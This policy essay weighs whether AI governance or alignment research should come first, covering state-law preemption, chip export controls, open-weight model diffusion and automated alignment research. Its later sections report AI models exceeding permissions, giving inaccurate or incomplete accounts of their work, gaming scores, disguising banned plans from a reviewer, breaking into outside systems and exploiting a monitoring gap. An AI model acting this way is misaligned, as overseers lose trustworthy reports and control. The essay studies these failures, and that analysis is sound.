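The companies are also divided, as Anthropic's support for Public First and OpenAI's later endorsement of binding rules show. In Stigler's theory an industry is powerful partly because its members want the same thing. Employees don't all take their employer's side either. Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules. It spent more than $1 million against each of two congressional candidates, and both candidates lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

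### Two years of trying to override state laws

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, is a better test of the AI industry's political power than elections, because AI companies and their allies have repeatedly asked for it and opponents have fought it each time.

In May 2025, the AI industry got its proposed moratorium on state AI laws through the House inside a very large budget bill that passed by a single vote. Senators then shortened the moratorium and limited it to states that wanted federal broadband grants, but Republican and Democratic governors still objected, many of them worried about child safety. In July, the Senate voted on the moratorium separately and rejected it by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it once he was going to lose.

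House Republican leaders then considered adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*, but that attempt failed too. In December 2025 President Trump instead issued an executive order that told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. States with laws the administration disliked could also lose some of their broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the plan depended on lawsuits and financial pressure. The task force existed by January, but the Commerce Department still hadn't finished its list in May, according to the National Law Review.

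In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan offered a compromise draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, while letting them regulate its use. In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. They could have faced fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The auditing duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

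| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal safety rules in return |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years and later five | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly, but it threatened lawsuits and lost grants | None |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Safety plans, audits and fines |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Audits and more incident reports |

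Preemption became harder to achieve within eighteen months, partly because state laws accumulated while Congress waited. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a group that favours light regulation, said in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Each new law gives a state's representatives something to defend, and companies that have already paid to comply with it have less to gain from removing it.

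The election made broad preemption even less likely. Democrats gained ground in the states as well as in Congress. Lau and colleagues report that the party will hold 30 governorships and has won full control of six more state governments. Trahan's revision, which lets states keep stronger rules, gives companies much less of the uniformity they want. If Republican senators or Trump block her revision, the state laws will remain in force.

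Companies can still try to weaken AI laws in the states, which may be why Meta and Google spent so much in California. They may also accept strict federal audits in exchange for a single set of national rules.

### Who benefits when nothing passes

Delay tends to favour whichever side is content with the present rules. A company that wants to avoid a federal safety law gains from each year of stalemate, but one that wants to override state laws loses because it needs Congress to act. Opponents of AI regulation in Washington who block a federal law could therefore end up with twenty different state laws instead.

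The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies have the most influence on technical subjects that voters ignore. Nvidia's record fits his argument. After months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. When the scandal of October 2026 put chip exports on the front pages, members of both parties pushed for stricter controls. A year's delay therefore helps the industry if voters lose interest in the subject, but another incident during that year would weaken its position.

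An industry can gain an advantage that outlasts its power. Crypto companies spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, and he lost. The following July, Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of the dollar. In 2026 the industry spent more than $64 million to keep Brown out, and he won, but his return doesn't repeal the law. If the Senate had accepted the House's ten-year moratorium in 2025, it would probably have blocked California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act well into the 2030s, however angry voters became in 2026. The risk of such lasting advantages is a stronger argument for early governance work than the claim that the industry grows steadily more powerful. Opponents of the moratorium had to be organised in the summer of 2025, because help a year later would have come too late.

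Barnett's view that the companies' political influence is reversible also fits the crypto industry's change of fortune, since campaign money can lose its effect within two years. Dependence on AI is likely to be harder to undo, because a town that has planned its school budget around a data center's taxes can't easily give them up. Three years of AI politics is too short a period to show how far this dependence has gone. Researchers could track it by measuring how much state tax revenue and retirement savings, and how many essential public services, depend on the companies that new laws would restrict.

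## How the spread of AI capabilities reduces the points where rules can be enforced

Even if legislators pass a law despite the AI industry's lobbying, officials still have to enforce it. They can send inspectors to every developer if only three companies can build a dangerous model, but they can do very little if anyone can download it onto a home computer. Advocates of putting governance first expect AI to spread in this way, so they think a law passed late would achieve less, even if legislators were just as willing to pass it.

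### Who controls the chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage of AI development controlled by so few actors that a government can enforce rules there. AI has four important chokepoints, including a model's unpublished weights (its trained parameters).

| Chokepoint | Who controls it | What a government can do there | How control weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | Designers such as Nvidia and AMD, manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung | Refuse export licences | Buyers smuggle chips or rent them abroad |
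| Large data centers | A few cloud companies and the biggest developers | Make operators identify their customers and report large training runs | The same training needs fewer chips each year |
| Frontier developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others | Require audits and tests | More companies can afford to build the same model |
| Unpublished weights | The developer | Order the developer to withdraw a model | The developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them |

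In January 2021, Amazon used its control over data centers to stop hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) suggests that cloud companies could also check who their customers are and shut down a model that is causing harm.

Weights are the easiest of the four to lose, because they are just a file. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options, and users can strip out the safeguards. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of extra safety work because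 the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A regulator who wanted to keep those weights private would have had to act before the two weeks ended.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown attribute such falls to better chips and better algorithms. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, which would have cut the cost only about fourfold over that period. Most of the 200-fold drop must therefore have come from elsewhere, mainly the algorithms.

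If the computation needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations will take

10²⁶ / gᵗ

after t years. If g is 3, that is 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations after three years, and if g is 6, it is 4.6 × 10²³.

Nobody knows g well. Older research that Pilz and colleagues cite gives about 1.7 for image recognition between 2012 and 2019, and about 2.5 when extended to 2022. Barnett's more recent sources give values from 3 to 60. If g were 60, the same training would take 4.6 × 10²⁰ operations after three years. A single modern AI chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could finish that in about two weeks, so g presumably can't stay at 60 for three years.

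Laws such as California's SB 53 keep the threshold fixed at 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers will keep exceeding it, but after three years another company could match the model that worried legislators with 27 or even 216 times less computation, without being covered by the law.

Data from the research organisation Epoch AI show this happening. On its capability index, which combines many tests, Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and Grok 4 scores 147. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶, or 86 times as many, although Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover xAI but not Moonshot, unless Moonshot also trained a model with far more computation.

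Better algorithms can't explain the whole difference, because an 86-fold saving in under seven months would imply a yearly factor of about 3,000. xAI may have used far more computation than it needed, and Moonshot may have trained its model partly on the answers of stronger ones (distillation). Either way, a company can match last year's frontier sooner than the average rate of progress would suggest.

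Lowering the threshold would cause other problems. A limit of 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations would cover Kimi K2.5 but also GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that took nearly four times as much computation and scores 22 points lower. It would still miss specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and took about 10²⁰ operations, a millionth of the usual threshold. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help people design biological weapons.

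Legislators could instead choose which companies to regulate by revenue and research spending, as Anthropic proposes, or let an agency redefine which models the law covers, as Winter and Bullock want. Both approaches would keep the law aimed at the largest developers, but neither would restore control over capabilities that smaller companies already have.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

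How long a government has to act depends partly on how soon an open-weight model matches the best private one. The table shows recent estimates, including some that Epoch AI lists in *Open-weight models*.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
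| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with difficulty ranging from technically minded beginner to expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The second kind required the model to break into a simulated company network that nobody was defending. On one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI gives the second result less weight because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking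 skill or can't carry out a long plan.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in cyber skills. In general capability, it found the model similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old, so the general lag may be longer than Epoch AI's four months. Private tests in *How far behind are open models* support this, suggesting that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, testers may overstate the gap when they use outside companies to run the open models, because some of those companies run them badly.

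The lag before open-weight models match an advance will probably vary with the size of the advance. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and AISI cautions that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match those jumps. British and American testers later jointly examined a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it was the best open-weight model so far at cyberattacks but was far behind the leading American models.

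Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI spent $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, on tasks that both models always solved. A criminal could therefore make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

### Why the largest developers stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The "access effect" is that more people can build a model of a given capability. The "performance effect" is that everyone can build a better model for the same money, including the companies that already spend the most.

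Suppose a leading developer spends $1 billion on a training run and a smaller one spends $10 million, and each dollar achieves four times as much every year. The smaller company will match the leader's first model after about 3.3 years, because 4 multiplied by itself 3.3 times is about 100. By then the leader will have a model that benefits from the same hundredfold saving, and will still be 3.3 years ahead. In general, if the leader spends R times as much and each dollar achieves g times as much every year, the lag in years is

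ln R / ln g.

If each dollar achieved eight times as much every year, the lag would shrink to 2.2 years. Faster progress therefore gives governments less time before a capability spreads, even though the leader's spending advantage is unchanged.

A government could lose control of every capability that exists today and still control the most advanced models, as long as it can regulate the few companies that build them. Since these companies usually discover new dangers first, requiring them to test their models and share the results can give everyone else some warning.

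The actual lag of a few months is much shorter than the 3.3 years in this example. Pilz and colleagues assume that people can use only models they have trained themselves, but publishing a model's weights removes that restriction at once. They also note that the lead could grow, because the biggest developers have increased their spending faster than others and now keep many of their methods secret. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

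A lead in AI capability doesn't help much when a task has a ceiling. Programs could already read more than 99% of handwritten digits in the early 2000s, so a better model has little left to gain. If helping someone make a known virus has a similar ceiling, an older model that reaches it will be as dangerous as a newer one. The leader's better model may not help with the defence, since designing a poison could be easier than finding the cure.

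Rules for frontier developers give even less protection against a model that nobody can control. A responsible company might recognise the danger and keep the model switched off, but training would keep getting cheaper until somebody less careful could build one. Pilz and colleagues think governments may need to prepare ways to restrict research on such models, and they doubt that even global oversight of computing could completely stop its spread.

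### Time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that controls can work at the frontier, but she doesn't accept that they can keep an older capability from criminals indefinitely. She points out that limits on chip sales can reduce the number of companies able to build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips but can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

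She compares AI to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first inspectors would only have to watch large mines and enrichment plants. Eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to watch every landowner. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that real nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. Even so, they took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and the American monopoly lasted only four years.

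Toner therefore wants governments to use what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its wide availability. Brockman's "defenders window" is the same idea applied to cyberattacks. In that time, governments could help power and water companies improve their security, have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues for adaptation, because restrictions block beneficial uses along with harmful ones and become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

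Suppose hospitals need 24 months to replace vulnerable software, and an open-weight model gains a new hacking skill six months after the first private model does. If the hospitals start when the skill first appears, they will be exposed for 18 months. If forecasters predict the skill a year ahead and the hospitals start then, they will be exposed for six. If developers also delay publishing open-weight models with that skill by another six months, the hospitals will finish in time. Toner recommends both better forecasts and limited delays of this kind.

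The time available may be shorter than she assumed. She wrote that a capability that needed a world-class computing cluster often runs on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later, but in August 2025 Epoch AI put the time at a year or less. Adapting can also help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. The programmers had published the fixes, which showed where the flaws were.

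Toner admits that adaptation could fail if AI advances very fast or several new threats arrive together. She also limits her argument to human misuse of AI, and is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

Her argument supports early governance work, though much of that work is training, stockpiling and engineering rather than drafting laws. It also implies that a year's delay would lose control of only some capabilities. If open-weight models lag by six months, a rule that arrives a year late can't contain the capabilities that appeared when it was due, but it can still apply to later ones. The loss is irreversible, so the harm depends on how dangerous the capabilities that spread in the meantime are. People who expect a catastrophic model within the year could therefore see the delay as disastrous.

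### Chip exports to China

The United States can restrict chip sales to China because American companies design the most advanced AI chips, but it has used this power inconsistently. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred exports of advanced AI chips to other countries for companies headquartered in China. The department didn't expressly say whether renting the chips counted as an export, so Chinese companies that couldn't buy them appeared to be free to rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Southeast Asian countries became some of the world's largest importers of the chips.

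The Trump administration then loosened the rules on direct sales. After agreeing in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, it stopped refusing licences by default and began to consider each application separately. According to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November 2026, chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers between December and May, and the department approved 879,868 (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). That would be enough for almost nine clusters of 100,000 chips, Barnett's upper estimate of what a leading model needs.

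Very few of the chips seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had delivered no H200s by May, that a Commerce official called shipments "very few" in July, and that Nvidia has since stopped shipping them. If all the chips had reached China, tightening the rules in November would have been too late to affect them.

The department published a new rule the same day as the licences. It covers data centers anywhere in the world that give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power on American-controlled chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can apply to chips that a data center installed years ago if it starts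 renting them to Chinese customers. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

Within days, Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips, and the chipmakers Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. After three years of changing policy, the American government could still enforce rules through the chip supply, but it has no comparable way to recall the weights of Kimi K2.5.

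The new rule also has a fixed limit, so it will weaken as algorithms improve. If a training run needs 10,000 chips today and that number falls by a factor of 3 each year, the run will fit under a limit of 750 chips in about 2.4 years, or in about a year and a half if the number falls by a factor of 6. Some training already fits, since 750 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could match all the computation used for Kimi K2.5 in a little over seven months.

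The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its export rules. The department had also backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation, but it now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. Its announcement, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), describes the new rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

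Congress could remove much of this uncertainty in the annual defence bill, which was still pending in early December. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers had revised the AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the proposals for the bill, to permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. A permanent ban in law would prevent a later administration from loosening the controls on its own, as Trump's did in December 2025.

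## Whether technical alignment research can safely be left until later

Governments that delay controls on chips and published weights permanently lose the chance to impose some of them. The case for putting governance first also depends on alignment research losing less from the same delay. People who would postpone the research expect AI to do much of it later, faster and more cheaply than humans can now. Their plan is safe only if the later work is more productive, is finished before anyone needs it, and is good enough to trust.

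### AI agents that fix known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and seeking more power than a task requires. Researchers had already published tests for all ten.

Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip. It saw the score and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues also kept one test per failure hidden from them altogether, and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

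For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method improved the model on the hidden test. Methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. But the improvements were partial. On sycophancy, the agents closed only about a quarter of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150.

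Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison. The humans could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. If the scores of 150 equally good methods varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best score would be about five points above the average. They first published the paper as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but later dropped "reliably" from the title and limited its claim to failures that are already well understood.

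People who would postpone alignment research want each generation of AI to align the next, and one of Anthropic's experiments comes close to this. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early Opus model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the model's score on that same audit, which is easier than making a model behave well in general. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

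If these results hold up, cheap AI labour could help a great deal, because alignment research is short of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Their agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model with supervision from only a weaker one.

### How much faster research has become

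OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a company where agents already do much of the routine work. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, its agents' total running time was shorter than its research staff's working time. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of the research staff.

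These figures measure effort, and OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents did very little of the high-level planning.

Faster research helps alignment only if it speeds up alignment work more than capability work. Suppose AI makes both three times as fast. Alignment researchers will do three years' work in one year, but the models they have to align will also arrive in a third of the time. OpenAI says it cannot assume that alignment will keep pace. Chen and colleagues give a reason it might not: harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Experiments on those failures could take far longer than half an hour, while researchers can measure capability gains more easily. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating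 its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same weekend the company published its figures.

### Research without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question, close to alignment research, was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. An agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to run the model, and chips for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

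They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help. They had read the literature, repaired crashed machines and run hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents showed poor judgement. Both started with sensible hypotheses, much like those in the original research, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got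 a similar result.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had done the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Both companies have since released stronger models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the help of a research version of Claude. The communities behind the proof-checking software Lean said they had verified it. AI can evidently contribute to extremely hard research, at least when a computer can check the answer.

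Postponement therefore makes most sense for fixing failures that researchers can already measure, and least for finding new failures and building tests for them, because the agents need those tests before they can start. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

### Releases that alignment problems delayed

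An unsolved alignment problem held up a major commercial product in 2026, when OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model sometimes exceeded its permissions and did not accurately report what it had done. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

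OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), so customers waited only about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Part of the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have remained in its replacement.

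OpenAI also paused training twice. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that in mid-August the company was still holding back its largest planned training run until it had "more evidence of alignment".

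The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot during training. This was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra (Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI cut off internet access and repaired its defences (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pauses are weaker evidence about alignment than the shelved release, since OpenAI spent much of the time on security and monitoring. Still, it would have needed less security if its agents had stayed within their instructions.

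AI companies' behavior and incentives could support the case for postponing alignment research. Companies have shown that they will sometimes wait for alignment work, which gives researchers more time. They also can't easily sell a model that ignores its instructions, so they have a commercial reason to fund the research themselves, and a donor's money may add little.

But the delays have lasted weeks, while some alignment research may take years because its steps must be done in sequence. Holding back one model also doesn't stop work on others. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power it used for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but heavier use of its other models offset about 85% of the drop. A company can keep using an unreleased model internally. Exame, summarising a report by Axios, says staff at OpenAI and Anthropic find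 some unreleased models harder to control, and some of these models may never reach the public. Anthropic, which had delayed a stage of training to improve safety, told Axios that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risks.

Companies also have the least commercial incentive to fix the failures that are hardest to see. Customers will complain about an assistant that deletes their files, but they cannot tell when one behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

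### Who checks alignment work done by AI

Developers monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but that its reasoning was harder to monitor. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning. The later safety report, as quoted by thezvi, shows that GPT-6.2 Astra was even harder to monitor in some tests.

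These two trends make progress harder to judge. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for its predecessor. If both models had misbehaved 100 times, and the monitors had caught 80 cases from the older model but only 40 from the newer one, the flags would have halved without any improvement in behaviour. Astra also did better in other alignment tests, so missed cases probably aren't the whole explanation, but a fall in flags is weaker evidence of improvement when monitors can observe less.

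*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a similar worry about the research itself. Its main concern is that AI systems doing alignment research might produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, rather than that they might sabotage the work or obviously fail to find a solution. The developer would then train the next model in the false belief that it was safe. This could happen without any bad intent if the research involves tasks that have no clear measure of success and whose results are hard for people to judge. The paper argues that alignment research has many such tasks.

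Chen and colleagues found that 39 of their agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, involved cheating. In most of these cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the automated reviewer. None of the results they reported came from cheating. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating they detected, and Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cases.

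Using the same model for both jobs matters because a second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If each of two reviewers misses 10% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. If they learned from the same data and overlook the same things, the figure stays close to 10%. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), OpenAI also uses AI agents to audit its models because fixed tests cover only known problems and models can learn to recognise the tests.

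Outside experts are a more independent check, but they depend on the company's cooperation. In a pilot review in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers said in October that they had not verified this. A law could give outside reviewers the right to check such fixes, so whether anyone can trust alignment research done by AI depends partly on governance. Lehane wrote in September that technical work inside individual companies would not be enough without shared standards for when to slow down or stop.

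*Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests a way to build trust in stages. AI would first do large amounts of empirical work, including experiments on how to supervise AI and detect deception. People could then use the improved methods to judge research that is harder to check. The plan becomes riskier if the AI might be scheming (pretending to cooperate while pursuing its own aims). Even without scheming, the plan needs people now who can judge the first experiments, so it is a much stronger argument for postponing the later stages of alignment research than for postponing the first.

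### Comparing the cost of waiting

A single ratio can summarize the combined effect of these considerations. It is the value of a unit of work done, say, two years from now, divided by the value of the same work done now. Delay reduces the work's value if the ratio is below 1 and increases it if the ratio is above 1.

For governance, suppose a political opening has a 60% chance of lasting through each year, and so a 36% chance of lasting two. Suppose also that waiting makes the work 1.5 times as valuable, because legislators will know more about the risks. The ratio is

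0.36 × 1.5 = 0.54.

For technical research, suppose work done in two years has a 70% chance of arriving in time, and AI makes it three times as productive. The ratio is

0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

Governance work loses almost half its value by waiting, while technical work more than doubles in value. Governance should go first.

Now suppose an opening that has closed reopens in time with probability 0.6. The chance of having an opening in two years rises to 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.6, or about 0.74, and the governance ratio rises to about 1.12. If technical work also has only a 30% chance of arriving in time, its ratio falls to 0.9, and technical research should go first.

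| | Technical work arrives in time 70% of the time (ratio 2.1) | Technical work arrives in time 30% of the time (ratio 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed openings don't return (ratio 0.54) | Governance first | Governance first |
| Closed openings return 60% of the time (ratio 1.12) | Governance first | Technical research first |

If a unit of each kind of work is worth the same today, neither expecting the policy window to reopen nor expecting technical research to arrive late is enough on its own to put technical research first. The two expectations are also hard to combine. If advanced AI is close, technical work is more likely to be late, but a closed window has less time to reopen, and the reverse is true if advanced AI is far off. Technical research comes first mainly for someone who expects alarming incidents to reopen the political debate often and alignment to take a long time even with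 AI's help.

The threefold gain from AI is the least certain number, because it assumes that the AI's results are correct. Suppose an undetected error does as much harm as a unit of correct work does good today. If half of the AI's work is wrong, each unit is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 on average, and the technical ratio falls from 2.1 to 0.7, still above governance's 0.54. But an error that persuades a company to trust a dangerous model could easily do ten times as much harm. If errors are that harmful and only one result in five is wrong, each unit is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4 on average. The ratio then falls to 0.28, and technical research should go first even if political openings never return.

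### The size of each benefit and people who cannot switch

The ratios don't show how much each kind of work is worth today, which matters when both are below 1. With ratios of 0.54 and 0.9, governance work loses 46% of its value by waiting and technical work loses 10%. If a unit of governance work is worth 1 today and a unit of technical work is worth 10, waiting loses 0.46 on the first and 1 on the second, so the technical research should go first. With these ratios, that is true whenever a unit of technical work is worth more than 4.6 times as much as a unit of governance work. If one ratio is above 1 and the other below, today's values don't affect the order, because one kind of work gains by waiting and the other loses.

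The ratios are also based on the assumption that people can save effort or move it between fields. A foundation can do this with money, but a researcher who does nothing this year can't do two years' work next year. Many specialists can't switch fields either. A congressional lawyer would take years to become a good alignment researcher, and someone who designs training methods may be of little use in drafting a bill. These people should mostly continue the work they are good at, whichever field ranks first in the table.

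The comparison is therefore most useful to donors and to people early in their careers who could work on either governance or technical research. Even a foundation that accepts the first set of numbers shouldn't pause funding for alignment research for two years. Experienced researchers would find other jobs, and the foundation would later need them to build tests for the AI agents and judge what the agents produce.
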